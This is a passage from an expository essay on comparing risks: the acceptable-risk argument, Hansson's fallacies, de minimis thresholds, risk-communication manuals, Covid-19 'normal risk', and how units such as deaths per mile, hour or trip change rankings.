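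Acceptability also depends on who pays for safety. In *Risk: A Guide to Controversy*, written for a National Research Council committee, Fischhoff asks who would have borne the cost of the grain lost to pests after a ban on EDB. If producers would have paid out of their profits, leaving the fumigant in bread looks callous. If bread prices would have risen, consumers would have paid for their own protection, and allowing the fumigant is easier to defend. EDB's score on the HERP index is the same in both cases.

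Wilson's rule of a fixed sum per life saved has a similar gap. The American risk researchers Adam Finkel and Branden Johnson give an example in *At last, empirical elicitations of the magnitudes of those risks* (2023). A policy would spare 1,000 people a 1 in 100 chance of death, at a cost of $1 to each of 100 million others. It would save 10 lives for $100 million, or $10 million each, so Wilson's rule rejects it. Some American agencies now value a life at more than $10 million and might approve the policy, but at $2 per person they would probably reject it too. Yet hardly anyone would miss $2, while each of the 1,000 people faces a danger that most of us would go to great lengths to avoid.

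In *Acceptable Risk: A Conceptual Proposal*, Fischhoff argues that decisions should weigh risks against benefits for individuals as well as for society. A technology can benefit a country on balance and still do more harm than good to a family living near it. Compensating the family can sometimes make the technology an option they would choose.

### Risks that nobody accepted

The acceptability argument also depends on people having accepted the older risk. In 1978 Fischhoff, Slovic and their colleagues tested this by asking 76 members of the League of Women Voters about 30 activities and technologies. The respondents generally thought the current risks were too high. They said they would accept more risk from activities they saw as more beneficial, but the current risks they perceived had little relationship to those benefits. Fox-Glassman and Weber revisited the study in *What makes risk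 acceptable?* (2016). The 76 civic-minded women and men in the original sample don't represent a whole country, but their answers show that some people live with risks they consider unacceptable.

Starr had inferred that society approved of such risks. As car travel spread, the death rate per hour of driving fell until it was close to the death rate from disease, and he thought this level probably represented "a true societal judgement". Otway and Cohen noted that Americans' disposable income roughly quadrupled while car travel grew about sevenfold, so more people may have driven simply because more of them could afford a car. They didn't claim that income was the whole explanation, but argued that the same records fit several accounts of why people drove and don't show how dangerous drivers believed their cars to be.

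People can't accept a risk they have never heard of. Shrader-Frechette cites a study in which EPA scientists analysed 100 consumer products and found 836 potentially toxic chemicals, 666 of which were missing from the manufacturers' safety data sheets. Sales of such a product aren't evidence that its buyers accept the risk from an unlisted chemical, although the chemical's presence doesn't show that the product is harmful.

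Other risks persist because their opponents lost or haven't won yet. If residents fight a refinery for ten years and it stays open, its risk hardly belongs in a table of accepted risks. A company that cites the refinery to justify a smaller plant next door is using the residents' failure to close the refinery as an argument against them.

### Hansson's fallacies

The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has sorted the common mistakes in public arguments about risk. Hansson (2004), in *Fallacies of risk*, names ten, including these:

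- **Sheer size:** people accept X, and Y is a smaller risk, so they should accept Y.
- **Converse sheer size:** people reject X, and Y is a larger risk, so they should reject Y.
- **Naturalness:** X is natural, so people should accept it.
- **The ostrich's fallacy:** nobody can detect a risk from X, so X poses no unacceptable risk.

The acceptability argument is the sheer size fallacy, and the example of the two drugs shows what is wrong with it. The converse, that we should reject any risk larger than one we already reject, is also wrong. A patient who refuses the first drug because a safer one is available might sensibly agree to an operation that kills 1 patient in 500 if the disease would otherwise kill him.

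Natural risks are often worth tolerating, but usually because there is no cheap way to reduce them, which is true of cosmic rays but not of radon. People also commit the naturalness fallacy in reverse, as when a shopper rejects an apple because the residue on it is synthetic, without asking what the residue does at that dose.

The ostrich's fallacy can lead people to overlook many deaths, and it is tempting because it sounds scientific. By Wilson's estimate of what studies of human populations can detect, a chemical that killed 1 in 100 of the people exposed to it could go unnoticed. If 100 million people were exposed, it would eventually kill a million of them.

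Hansson also calls it a fallacy to think that weighing risks against benefits requires putting a price on the risks. The drug table used a price to make the switch at $36 easy to see, but a patient can prefer the safer drug without deciding what his life is worth.

Calling the argument a fallacy doesn't refute its more modest version, in which the new risk is also more useful and more freely chosen than the old one. Few speakers add those conditions. Slovic, Kraus and Covello used mock jurors to test whether audiences notice the omission.

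### Risks too small to deserve a decision

A defender can concede all this and still reply that some risks, which lawyers and regulators call de minimis, are too small to justify comparing options. *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk* (Smith 2022) begins with a cook who has run out of an ingredient and wonders whether to drive to the shops. Few cooks would stop to weigh the chance of a fatal crash, and doing so before every errand would take too much time. Regulators have limited time too, and an agency that studied every trace of every chemical would have little left for serious risks.

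People may ignore a risk because they can do nothing about it, rather than because it is small. In 1777 the French naturalist Buffon reasoned that people can ignore any chance smaller than about 1 in 10,000, because a man of 56 has about that chance of dying within the next day and pays no attention to it. But if a pill could remove the danger, he would probably take it.

The modern threshold of one in a million comes from the regulation of drug residues in meat. American law let farmers give cancer-causing drugs to livestock as long as no residue could be found in the meat, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had to decide how sensitive the test should be. In 1961, Nathan Mantel and Ray Bryan of the National Cancer Institute had suggested treating a lifetime risk of 1 in 100 million as virtually safe. The FDA proposed that figure in 1973 but settled on one in a million in 1977. The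 agency made this practical judgment without asking the public which risks they considered negligible, and the hundredfold change shows how much discretion it had.

The Supreme Court gave a much lower example in a 1980 case about benzene in workplaces. It said that a one-in-a-billion chance of fatal cancer from a drink of chlorinated water would clearly be insignificant. If that is the risk per drink, someone who has eight drinks a day for 70 years runs a total risk of about 1 in 5,000, which is 200 times the FDA's line.

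Finkel and Johnson used two surveys, with a total of 1,350 respondents, to look for the points at which a risk, or the cost of a regulation, becomes too small to matter or too large to tolerate. In one survey, they asked about a rare and rapidly fatal disease caused by a consumer product. They asked for the lifetime risk "so small you would not spend a moment thinking about it", and for the risk so large that the respondent would object on ethical grounds to ever having to face it. In the other survey, they asked the same questions about costs.

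| Question | Typical answer |
|---|---|
| Risk too small to matter | 1 in 770,000 over a lifetime |
| Risk too large to tolerate | 1 in 570 over a lifetime |
| Cost too small to matter | $25 a year |
| Cost too large to tolerate | $775 a year |

The first answer is very close to one in a million. This is the best evidence so far that the regulators' threshold matches what ordinary people think, although some respondents may have been using "one in a million" as a stock phrase for something that won't happen.

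Individual answers varied widely, and some people struggled with the question. One respondent chose 1 in 35 as the intolerable risk because it was the chance of being called on in class without knowing the answer. Shrader-Frechette notes that 30% of those in the risk survey got none of four elementary probability questions right, and only 27% got three or four. She also objects that people buy consumer products for their benefits, so the answers may not apply to emissions from a plant that gives its neighbours no benefit. Finkel and Johnson told respondents to consider the product's moderate benefits when they chose an intolerable risk, so that number can't be separated from those benefits.

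Small risks also add up. The survey reminded respondents of this, but Shrader-Frechette thinks it made the problem sound hypothetical. She cites an estimate that the median American's body contains about 1,800 toxic chemicals. She accepts that detecting a chemical doesn't show that it does harm, and most of them may carry little or no risk. Still, the survey's own numbers support her concern, because about 1,350 separate risks, each just small enough to ignore, would together reach the level that respondents found intolerable. A threshold for single risks is therefore safe only if someone also keeps track of how many risks fall below it.

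The philosophers Lundgren and Stefánsson raise a more basic objection. Suppose two paints for a playground are identical, except that one adds a chance of cancer small enough for the rule to ignore. The rule has to rate the paints as equally good, but any sensible buyer would choose the safer one. The example shows that a tiny risk still counts for something, but it is a weaker objection to the idea that a buyer needn't spend a week searching for such differences. She should buy the safer paint if she happens to know which one it is, but she can stop looking if finding out would take a lot of time or money.

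The level below which a risk can be ignored should also be lower for a government than for an individual, because one government decision can cover everybody. If all 340 million Americans ran a lifetime risk of 1 in 770,000, about 440 of them would die of it, or roughly six a year. No single person need think about such a risk, but at $4 million per life, removing it would be worth about $25 million a year. Removing it can also cost far too much, even when each person pays little. Somebody who paid $25 a year for 70 years to avoid that risk would spend $1,750, or more than $1.3 billion per death prevented, though respondents would consider both the cost and the risk trivial.

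### Taking a larger risk for the same benefit

Defenders also reply that risk comparisons can reveal inconsistent choices. Suppose a man refuses to fly to a wedding because planes are dangerous, and drives 600 miles instead. At King's College London's rate, the drive carries 12 micromorts, far more than the flight. Both journeys serve the same purpose, so he can't justify his choice by saying that driving is more useful. If he is avoiding the plane for safety, he has made a mistake, and comparing the two risks would show him that.

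He may have other reasons for driving. He might want to bring his dog, or he might find flying so frightening that he would rather spend a day on the motorway. Given the comparison, he has to give a reason for his choice, but the comparison doesn't show whether that reason is good enough. Similarly, a town that rejects a small plant while keeping a more dangerous one that makes the same product has to explain why. If it is trying to close the other plant too, that is a perfectly good explanation.

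This reply works because it holds the benefit fixed and compares real alternatives, as *Acceptable Risk* recommends. The same reasoning doesn't extend to the plant manager's comparison with driving, because driving to the meeting and breathing his emissions aren't alternative ways for the residents to get the same benefit.

### What each side keeps

The critics have shown that whether a risk is acceptable always depends on the alternatives, however small the risk is. Shrader-Frechette notes that the EPA itself concluded that it could not identify a fixed level of acceptable risk for all cases. Defenders can still argue that, to save effort, people may stop investigating a risk once it is very small, provided that such risks are few and nobody knows of a cheap way to avoid them. They can also ask for a reason when somebody takes the larger of two risks for the same benefit.

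The critics' approach takes more work to apply, because somebody has to list the options and there is nearly always another to consider. Mary O'Brien, who campaigned for pollution prevention, complained that risk analysts ask which environmental problems we can ignore when they should ask how we can avoid exposure to hazards. The National Academies reply that both questions leave out cost. A regulator who pursued every avoidable exposure would soon spend billions on the last traces of harmless substances, so even a critic needs a way to decide when to stop.

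At the meeting, the plant manager should tell the residents what a cleaner process would cost, how much of the risk it would remove and who would pay for it. They need this information, and a comparison with the danger of their drive doesn't provide it.

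## The view that comparisons can inform but not justify

A plant manager who tells residents what cleaner equipment would cost still has to explain how large the present risk is, and few people can picture a 2 in a million chance of cancer. On the view that comparisons can inform but not justify, he may use a comparison to explain the number, as long as he lets the residents decide whether to accept the risk.

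The 1988 manual for plant managers, *Risk Communication, Risk Statistics, and Risk Comparisons*, by Covello, Slovic and Sandman, gives the fullest version of this view. A new federal right-to-know law was making chemical companies disclose more, and Covello and colleagues expected managers to face many more questions from their neighbours. In a note to the online edition, Sandman recalls that the industry association mainly wanted the manual for the tables of everyday risks at the back, and that he and his co-authors wrote the other chapters to soften those tables.

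They advise a manager to admit that his company has an interest in making the risk look small, and to direct residents to inspectors, independent experts and even the company's opponents, so that residents don't have to take his word for anything.

### Five ranks of comparison

The manual sorts comparisons into five ranks, from most to least acceptable to an audience. Its examples involve an imaginary plant that makes ethylene oxide, a gas hospitals use to sterilise instruments. The plant is in Evanston, a midwestern town of 3,500 people. On worst-case assumptions, its emissions would cause 0.007 extra cancers in the town over 70 years, a lifetime risk of 2 in a million for each resident.

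| Rank | Kinds of comparison | Example from Evanston |
|---|---|---|
| First | The same risk at two times, with a legal standard, or as different experts estimate it | The risk is 40% lower than a year ago, when the plant installed scrubbers |
| Second | Acting and not acting, alternative solutions, the same risk in other places | New equipment would cut the worst case from 0.007 cancers to 0.005 |
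| Third | Average and peak risk, one source and all sources of the same harm | About 875 of the 3,500 residents will get cancer from all causes |
| Fourth | Risk and cost, risk and benefit, workers and neighbours, other causes of the same disease | A yearly chest X-ray carries twice the cancer risk of the emissions |
| Fifth | Unrelated risks | Lightning is at least 140 times as likely to kill a resident as the emissions are to cause cancer |

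The order depends on how far the speaker seems to be deciding for the audience that the risk is acceptable. A resident who hears that the risk has fallen by 40% learns something about the plant and can still reply that the risk is too high. If the manager instead compares the risk to that of being struck by lightning, she will probably suspect that he wants her to stop asking questions.

Comparisons with a standard don't fit this principle well. A legal limit already contains somebody's judgment about what people should put up with, so "half the permitted level" implies that a risk is acceptable more directly than a comparison with lightning does. Comparison with a standard presumably ranks high because the judgment comes from a public agency instead of the company. That helps only if residents trust the agency and the limit is sensible.

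If a plant's emissions might cause lung cancer, its manager could make a fourth-rank comparison by saying that they cause far less of it than natural radon in the ground does. This is more relevant than a comparison with driving, because both hazards cause the same disease, but it ignores the distinction many people draw between natural and man-made risks. The manager could make nearly the same point with a third-rank comparison by saying that the plant would raise the town's yearly lung cancers from 500 to 500.15. The total includes cancers from radon, but he doesn't single out radon as a reason for residents to excuse the plant's emissions.

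Some fifth-rank comparisons are worse than others. Comparing emissions with food additives is merely irrelevant, but comparing them with driving without a seat belt sets an involuntary risk beside one that people choose and control. Comparing them with peanut butter may be worse still, because people at least know that driving is dangerous. A manager who tells mothers that his emissions are safer than the peanut butter their children eat will sound patronising, and they probably won't believe him.

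A manager who insists on a fifth-rank comparison should first say that he is comparing apples and oranges and wants only to show the size of the risk, and Covello and colleagues provide a script for this. In another of their fifth-rank scripts, however, the manager begins by saying he is convinced that the emissions pose no threat to anyone's health. He has drawn the conclusion before making the comparison, which is not allowed under the middle view.

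### What the ranking leaves out

A comparison can rank high and still be invalid, because the ranking only predicts how acceptable an audience will find it. In one first-rank script, the manager says that no worker has had the kind of cancer associated with ethylene oxide, and that on this evidence "the risk is zero". Elsewhere Covello and colleagues give the plant's record as about 10,000 person-years of work and name the cancer as brain cancer. Roughly 6 Americans in 100,000 develop brain cancer each year, so we would expect fewer than one case in such a workforce if the gas were harmless, and finding none is very weak evidence that it is. The manager commits Hansson's ostrich's fallacy while using one of the kinds of comparison ranked most acceptable.

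A low-ranked comparison can also be the most useful one. In the fourth-rank example, the company plans to spend more than $2 million to cut the risk by more than a quarter. If this is the equipment from the second-rank example, it would prevent 0.002 cancers over 70 years, at a cost of about $1 billion per cancer prevented. That is 250 times what Wilson would have regulators spend to save a life. Residents might reasonably ask the company to spend the money on something else, but they can't see the reason to ask unless the manager tells them the cost.

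The fifth-rank examples also contain mistakes. The manual's own tables put the risk of death from lightning at 0.5 per million a year, or 35 per million over 70 years. That is about 17 times the risk from the plant, not 140 times as stated. The manager also equates the emissions with four hours in Denver, but at Wilson's rate of one in a million for two months there, it should be four months. The basic risk estimate is inconsistent too. The introduction to the Evanston example gives 0.007 cancers per year, while the scripts give 0.007 over 70 years. If the yearly figure were right, the plant would be four times as dangerous as lightning. Three specialists in risk communication made these mistakes while warning managers to check their numbers, so a busy manager is unlikely to do better.

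Covello, Slovic and Sandman based the ranking on their experience and had not tested it. In *What Do We Know About Making Risk Comparisons?* (1990), Roth, Morgan and colleagues found no correlation between the ranking and people's own judgments of 14 of the manual's statements. Sandman has since conceded that research did not support all of the manual's "seat-of-the-pants conclusions", though he stands by the advice against the worst comparisons.

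### Two risk ladders

A committee of the National Research Council, which advises the American government, reached a similar position in *Improving Risk Communication* (National Academies Press, 1989). In the chapter *Common Misconceptions About Risk Communication*, the committee gives the example of a homeowner whose yearly risk of dying in a fire is about a tenth of her risk of dying on the road. She would still be foolish to ignore a faulty stove. The committee recommended using several comparisons at once, since people may misjudge any one familiar risk and scientists may dispute any one estimate.

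The committee contrasted a poor risk ladder with a better one. The poor ladder ranks risks by yearly deaths per million people, from smoking a pack of cigarettes a day down through motorcycling, firefighting, driving, a daily diet soda and diagnostic X-rays to lightning and tornadoes. Readers can't tell how long each exposure lasts, or whether the motorcycling figure applies to motorcyclists or to everybody. Each risk appears as a single number with no indication of uncertainty. The ladder also mixes risks that people regard very differently.

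The better ladder was a chart that helped householders understand a radon measurement. It gave a range for the lifetime risk of dying from radon at each level. The risk rose from 1–3 deaths per 1,000 people at the lowest level to more than 200 per 1,000 at the highest. The chart also listed comparable risks of fatal lung cancer from smoking, asbestos and X-rays beside these figures.

The committee preferred the radon ladder because it had "fewer deficiencies", but it listed five weaknesses for each comparison. The radon ladder left out how much time people spent indoors, for example, and its colours could mislead. Its real advantages are that it covers one disease, specifies the period and shows uncertainty. It also helps a householder who finds her level on the chart decide whether to install a fan.

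Both ladders used scales on which equal steps represent unequal increases in risk, and the committee criticised them for this. But on a linear scale, nobody could distinguish the small risks that people usually argue about. If 10,000 deaths per million were marked one metre up a wall, one death per million would be a tenth of a millimetre from the floor.

The radon chart ranks only fourth in the manual's system because it compares one cause of lung cancer with others. Yet it seems much less likely to offend than the plant manager's remark about radon. Officials were using smoking to show that a natural hazard was serious, and they had no emissions of their own to excuse. An audience's reaction may depend as much on the speaker's motive as on the kind of comparison.

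Some critics distrusted risk communication altogether. The committee quotes Ellen Silbergeld, a scientist at the Environmental Defense Fund, who called it a "shield for inaction". That danger is real, since explaining a risk is usually cheaper than reducing it. But residents who understand the size of a risk can better judge whether a company's inaction is reasonable.

### A year of "normal" risk

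Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, the statistician David Spiegelhalter noticed that the risk of dying from the disease rose with age in much the same way as the risk of dying from all other causes. In *Use of “normal” risk to improve understanding of dangers of covid-19* (2020), he proposed using people's normal risk of death to explain their risk from Covid-19. For the whole population of England and Wales, infected or not, he converted each age group's Covid-19 deaths over 16 weeks from March to June 2020 into extra days of its usual risk of death.

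| Age | Died with Covid-19 | Extra days of normal risk |
|---|---|---|
| 5–14 | 1 in 2.4 million | 2 |
| 35–44 | 1 in 20,000 | 16 |
| 65–74 | 1 in 807 | 31 |
| 90 and over | 1 in 49 | 36 |

The chance of dying was almost 50,000 times as high for the oldest group as for schoolchildren, a range that few people can picture. Measured in days of normal risk, the range is only 18-fold. This is easier to grasp, but the amount of risk in a normal day depends on age. At the death rates in his data, the normal risk of dying in a year is about 1 in 12,000 for a schoolchild and about 1 in 5 for someone over 90.

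For people who caught the virus, the early estimates suggested that infection added about a year's worth of normal risk. By July the figure looked somewhat higher than a year for people over 55 and lower for younger people. Spiegelhalter reports that some readers took "about the same as the annual risk" to mean that the virus added nothing. In fact it roughly doubled their risk. If *p* is the normal chance of dying this year and infection adds an independent chance of the same size, the total is:

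1 − (1 − *p*)² = 2*p* − *p*²

For a small *p*, this is almost exactly 2*p*. For a frail person with a 60% chance of dying within the year, it is 84%.

Journalists also confused the risk to the whole population with the risk to people who were already ill, as Spiegelhalter complained in the Winton Centre for Risk and Evidence Communication's *COVID*. Official statisticians had found that people from ethnic minorities in Britain were about twice as likely to die from Covid-19, perhaps partly because they were more likely to catch it. The BBC reported that they were 90% more likely to die once seriously ill, which the figures did not show.

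The comparison resembles those in the manual's third rank, because it compares one cause of death with all causes for people of the same age. But calling the risk "normal" doesn't show that it is acceptable, though the word can suggest this. The same is true of background radiation. Spiegelhalter stresses that his figures leave out both long illness among survivors and the risk of passing the virus to others. They are also averages, and most healthy people have a much lower risk of dying, with or without the virus.

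Sundar (2020), in the letter *“Normal” risk and dangers of covid-19*, objected that people aren't aware of a normal risk of death in their daily lives. This is a serious problem for using that risk as a basis for comparison. If a 40-year-old doesn't know that her yearly risk is around 1 in 900, hearing that infection might roughly double it won't help her judge whether the result is large. Sundar, an oncologist, added that patients want to know their own vulnerability and that doctors would prefer a score based on the individual patient. Such a score would be more useful in a hospital, but the patient would still need help understanding it. Spiegelhalter wanted the comparison carefully evaluated before anyone built it into a tool for the public, and his colleagues in Cambridge later tested ways of presenting Covid-19 risks.

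### Background radiation in official advice

Health agencies still use comparisons to explain radiation. The UK Health Security Agency publishes a list of doses that includes 100 grams of Brazil nuts at 0.01 mSv, a transatlantic flight at 0.08 mSv and the average Briton's yearly dose of 2.7 mSv. The list avoids some faults of the poor 1989 ladder because every entry is a dose in the same unit. But it mixes single events with yearly totals, so readers have to notice which entries are which.

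The World Health Organization's 2016 guide to discussing children's scans with their families converts doses into equivalent periods of natural background radiation. The 2 mSv dose from a head scan, for example, equals about ten months of the world's average natural dose. Parents can learn from this how large the dose is, but not how dangerous it is, and children are generally more sensitive to radiation than adults.

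## How the unit of measurement changes the ranking

Even a speaker who only wants to inform has to state a risk in some unit, and the unit can decide which of two risks looks larger. Edmund Crouch and Richard Wilson gave an example from American coal mining in their book *Risk/Benefit Analysis* (1982). Between 1950 and 1970 the number of deaths per ton of coal went down, while the number of deaths per thousand miners went up. Laird, in *Risk Assessment and Occupational Health*, gives the figures:

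| | 1950 | 1970 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths per million tons of coal | 1.15 | 0.42 | −63% |
| Deaths per thousand miners | 1.33 | 1.81 | +36% |
| Miners at work | 483,000 | 144,000 | −70% |

Both trends can occur together because deaths per ton equal deaths per miner multiplied by miners per ton. New machines let companies dig slightly more coal with 70% fewer workers. This cut the number of miners per ton by about three-quarters, so deaths per ton fell even though the risk to each remaining miner rose.

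The rise in deaths per miner is less certain than the fall in deaths per ton, because it depends on which years are compared. The US Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) publishes yearly counts of miners and deaths in *Coal Fatalities for 1900 Through 2025*. Deaths per thousand miners fell from 1.78 in 1951 to 1.27 in 1971. Averaging the five years around each of the original dates gives 1.54 and 1.55. So deaths per ton fell sharply, but the risk to each miner stayed about the same.

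Weeks and Fox (1983), in *Fatality Rates and Regulatory Policies in Bituminous Coal Mining, United States, 1959-1981*, likewise found no decline in the death rate of underground miners from 1950 to 1969, but a significant one from 1970 to 1980, after Congress passed a mine safety law in 1969. A legislator who looked only at deaths per ton would have seen an industry improving quickly without any new law.

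Crouch and Wilson thought deaths per ton were more appropriate "from a national point of view", and deaths per thousand workers perhaps more relevant to a labour leader. Laird objects that this treats total deaths as a matter of public interest and the danger to each miner as a matter for a pressure group. The objection is fair, but the national total also matters to miners and their families, since 383 fewer miners died in 1970 than in 1950. Somebody still has to decide whether it is better for 144,000 people to face a higher risk or for 483,000 to face a lower one, which can't be determined from the death records.

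### Flying and driving

Comparisons of flying with driving usually count deaths per mile, which favours flying. We need one figure for each to see how much the comparison depends on the unit.

For driving, the Department for Transport's *Reported road casualties in Great Britain, provisional estimates* give 4.6 deaths per billion vehicle miles in the year to June 2025, including deaths of pedestrians and cyclists. According to What Car?'s *Four road deaths a day in 2024* (2025), 692 (43%) of the 1,602 people killed on British roads in 2024 were in cars. The risk to people in cars is therefore roughly 2 deaths per billion miles, or one micromort per 500 miles or so. This estimate uses the mileage of all vehicles and ignores passengers, but these two errors have opposite effects. King's College London's figure of 50 miles per micromort fits American roads of the 1970s much better than British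 roads today.

Barnett (2007), in *Measure for Measure*, estimates that a passenger who picked a domestic jet flight at random in a developed country between 2000 and 2006 had a 1 in 70 million chance of dying on it, which is equivalent to 14.3 deaths per billion passenger flights. The average American domestic flight covered about 750 miles. The table below compares such a flight, assumed to take two hours, with a five-mile drive at 30 miles an hour.

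| Deaths per billion | Driving | Flying | Which is more dangerous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miles | 2 | 14.3 ÷ 750 = 0.019 | Driving, about 100 times |
| Hours | 2 × 30 = 60 | 14.3 ÷ 2 = 7.1 | Driving, about 8 times |
| Trips | 2 × 5 = 10 | 14.3 | Flying, about 1.4 times |

The reversal in the last row is sensitive to the estimate of flight risk. The flight figure is nearly twenty years old, and if the risk per flight has since fallen by a third, the drive is the more dangerous trip. With Barnett's figure for the 1990s, 1 in 13 million, the flight would be almost eight times as dangerous as the drive. The estimate also depends on which deaths are counted, and Barnett leaves out terrorism. The journalist Sid Perkins reports another estimate, of just under 1 in 10 million per nonstop flight, for a decade in which 232 of the 433 passengers killed were on the planes hijacked on 11 September 2001.

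The ranking changes because distance affects the risk of driving much more than the risk of flying. Of the 15 American domestic jet flights that ended in fatal accidents between 1987 and 2006, only one got into trouble at cruising altitude. A long flight is therefore hardly more dangerous than a short one, and Barnett estimates that flying from Montreal to Vancouver with two stops is about three times as risky as flying nonstop, although the distance is practically the same. Deaths per mile is thus a poor measure of the risk of flying, but it suits motorway driving, where the danger is spread almost evenly along the route.

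Flying is still safer than driving for any distance people would fly, because at the rates in the table a drive becomes as dangerous as a flight at about seven miles. For the man who drove 600 miles to a wedding, the British rate gives 1.2 micromorts instead of 12, which is still more than 80 times the risk of the flight. The difference is larger on American roads. The Journalist's Resource reports 7.3 deaths per billion passenger miles in cars and light trucks between 2000 and 2009, which puts the break-even distance at two miles. The last row of the table compares the risks of two different outings, so it doesn't help a traveller choose how to reach one destination.

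Statisticians disagree about the best unit. Barnett examined nine measures of airline safety and prefers the risk per flight. The choice of measure affects trends in risk as well as levels. Between the early 1970s and the mid-1980s, accidents on American domestic jets more than doubled, while accidents that killed more than half the passengers fell by a factor of eight.

Morris (2015), in *Motor Vehicle Occupant Fatality Risk Based on Person-Time Exposed*, argues for hours in every kind of transport. His objection to miles is that they mix up danger with speed:

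deaths per mile = deaths per hour ÷ miles per hour

If driving at 100 miles an hour is less than twice as dangerous per hour as driving at 50, it is safer per mile. Morris calls this result absurd, but it would hold for somebody with 100 miles to go, who spends half as long on the road at the higher speed. Morris notes that crashes become more frequent and more severe as speed rises, so the faster trip probably isn't safer in practice. His objection to measuring risk per mile works better for comparing times of day or kinds of driver, where nobody has a fixed distance to cover.

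### Slovic's list of units

In *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science* (1999), the psychologist Paul Slovic argues that "danger is real, but risk is socially constructed". As one illustration, he lists ways to express the risk of death from a toxic chemical. An analyst can estimate the loss of life expectancy, or count deaths per million people in the country, per million people living near the source, per factory, per ton released, per ton produced or per million dollars of product. The same number of people die whichever measure is used, but the analyst chooses which deaths to count together and what to divide them by. Four of these choices cause most of the problems in published comparisons.

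Dividing deaths by the whole population makes a danger look small if few people face it. MSHA counted 8 deaths among 62,246 coal miners in 2025, which is 1 for every 7,800 miners but 1 for every 42 million Americans. Dividing by population can also reverse a ranking. Americans travel far more by car than by bicycle, and the League of American Bicyclists' *The Case for Making the Best of Limited Safety Data* gives yearly American death rates of 7.6 per 100,000 people for passenger vehicles and 0.26 for bicycles, a 29-fold difference. In Britain, where road.cc reports 25 cyclist deaths per billion miles in 2025, cycling is about 12 times as dangerous per mile as travelling in a car. A health minister can still use deaths per head, but not deaths per mile, to see where most of the deaths are.

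The choice of period can reverse a ranking too, as it did for the plant manager's emissions, which were less dangerous than the drive to the meeting over a day but more dangerous over a year. A writer who converts a rate into a lifetime risk can also change the unit without noticing. *A Comparison of Risk*, a page from the US Department of Transportation, starts from 1.3 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles and concludes that a person who drives 770,000 miles in a lifetime has a 1 in 100 chance of dying in a car accident. But that rate includes everyone killed per vehicle mile, including passengers and pedestrians, while the conclusion is about one driver. The rate of 7.3 deaths per billion passenger miles gives a chance of about 1 in 180.

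Counting deaths gives a child's death the same weight as a 90-year-old's. Counting lost years of life, as Cohen did, gives the child's death far more weight. Suppose one hazard kills 100 people a year who each had 9 years left, and another kills 20 who each had 60 years left. The first causes five times as many deaths, but the second causes more lost years of life, 1,200 compared with 900. An analyst who chooses either unit takes a position, perhaps unintentionally, on the old ethical question of whether an old person's death matters less than a young person's.

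An average can also hide people in much greater danger. Suppose a plant has 100,000 neighbours. The 1,000 who live at its gate each face a risk of 50 micromorts a year and the rest face half a micromort, so the average is about one. A second plant exposes each of its 100,000 neighbours to two micromorts a year. It will kill about twice as many people, but the worst-off neighbours of the first plant face 25 times the risk of anyone near the second. A regulator who wants to prevent as many deaths as possible should start with the second plant, while one who thinks nobody should bear an extreme risk should start with the first.

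Road deaths are just as uneven. Morris found the highest risk per hour among young men travelling late at night and in the early morning at weekends. These hours account for a large share of the deaths but a small share of all driving, so they barely affect the average. A single figure for "driving" therefore overstates the risk for a parent on the school run and greatly understates it for a 20-year-old going home at three on a Sunday morning.

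### One dose in three units

Radiation is a clear example because regulators have standard factors for converting a dose into other units. In a study of food after the Fukushima accident, Murakami and colleagues estimated that people in Tokyo were receiving 0.0010 mSv a year from radioactive caesium in their diet. They also expressed this dose in two other ways.

To get cancer deaths, they multiplied the dose by a lifetime risk of 4% per sievert. A dose of 0.0010 mSv is a millionth of a sievert, so:

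0.000001 Sv × 0.04 per Sv = 0.00000004

This is 0.0040 deaths per 100,000 people from one year's food, or 0.04 micromorts each.

To get loss of life expectancy, they multiplied the dose by 0.00055 years per mSv:

0.0010 mSv × 0.00055 years per mSv = 0.00000055 years

A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so the loss is 17 seconds.

An official could add a fourth version by multiplying the 0.04 micromorts by Tokyo's roughly 13.5 million residents, which gives about half a death citywide from each year's food. "Seventeen seconds" and "half a death" may leave very different impressions, though it would take experiments to find out.

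Each conversion adds an assumption. Murakami and colleagues based the dose on samples of food from shops. The death figure also depends on the linear no-threshold model, and would be 0.0050 instead of 0.0040 with the 5% per sievert that the NRC uses. The 17 seconds depend on all of this and on how old people are when radiation kills them. Seconds are therefore easier to picture than a dose, but further from anything measured.

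The three units rank risks from small doses of radiation in the same order, because each is a fixed multiple of the dose. The order can change when the comparison includes a different hazard. The researchers' factors of 0.00055 years per mSv and 0.00004 deaths per mSv imply a loss of about 14 years of life per cancer death, while a road accident that kills a 40-year-old takes about 35 years. A road risk of 0.0020 deaths per 100,000 would therefore shorten a 40-year-old's life expectancy by 22 seconds, five more than the caesium in the food, even though it is half as likely to kill.

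### Does the decision fix the unit?

One answer is that the right unit depends on the decision being made. A traveller going to Vancouver needs the risk per journey for each way of getting there. A mine regulator judging whether a pit is fit to work in needs the risk per miner or, better, per hour underground. A government choosing between coal and uranium needs deaths per unit of electricity. Spiegelhalter and Pearson (2010) follow this approach in *Understanding uncertainty*, giving the risks of scuba diving and horse riding per outing because hours don't seem to reflect the choices people make.

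I think this is right as far as it goes, and it disposes of many bad comparisons.

Knowing exactly what the decision is doesn't always settle which unit to use. Suppose a company asks a regulator to let it install a machine that would have the same effects in one mine that mechanization had on American coal as a whole: fewer miners, fewer deaths and at least as much danger for each miner who stays. Deaths per ton would fall, but deaths per miner would not.

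A similar conflict arises when people do more of something as it gets safer. The National Academies' *Key Transportation Indicators* (2002) describes a dispute over whether American trucks were becoming more dangerous. Deaths were rising while deaths per truck mile were falling, and both figures were correct because trucks were covering more miles. Donnelly, in *how road deaths are counted and why the math matters*, relays a comparison between counting road deaths per mile and counting cancer deaths per cigarette smoked. The comparison illustrates the problem, although it is unfair to driving, which gets people to work. If a country halves its deaths per mile and its people drive twice as far, the same number die, and whether that is progress depends on what the extra driving was worth to them.

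Sometimes the choice of unit depends on what data are available. According to the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Develop common denominators for safety measures*, American programmes for private flying and recreational boating mainly counted deaths or injuries because they had no reliable measure of how much flying or boating people did. A count may be the best available measure, but it can't show whether boating is more dangerous than driving.

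The argument that a new risk is acceptable because it is "no larger" than an accepted one has a problem even before questions of consent or benefit arise. "No larger" has no definite meaning until someone picks a unit, and a speaker who has seen the numbers can pick the unit that suits him. The choice of unit also complicates the view that comparisons can inform without justifying, because even a speaker who only wants to inform has to choose one. He can tell his audience which unit he chose and whether another reasonable unit would reverse the ranking.

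### A test for published comparisons

A reader can check most comparisons with five questions:

1. Whose deaths does each number count, per what, and over how long?
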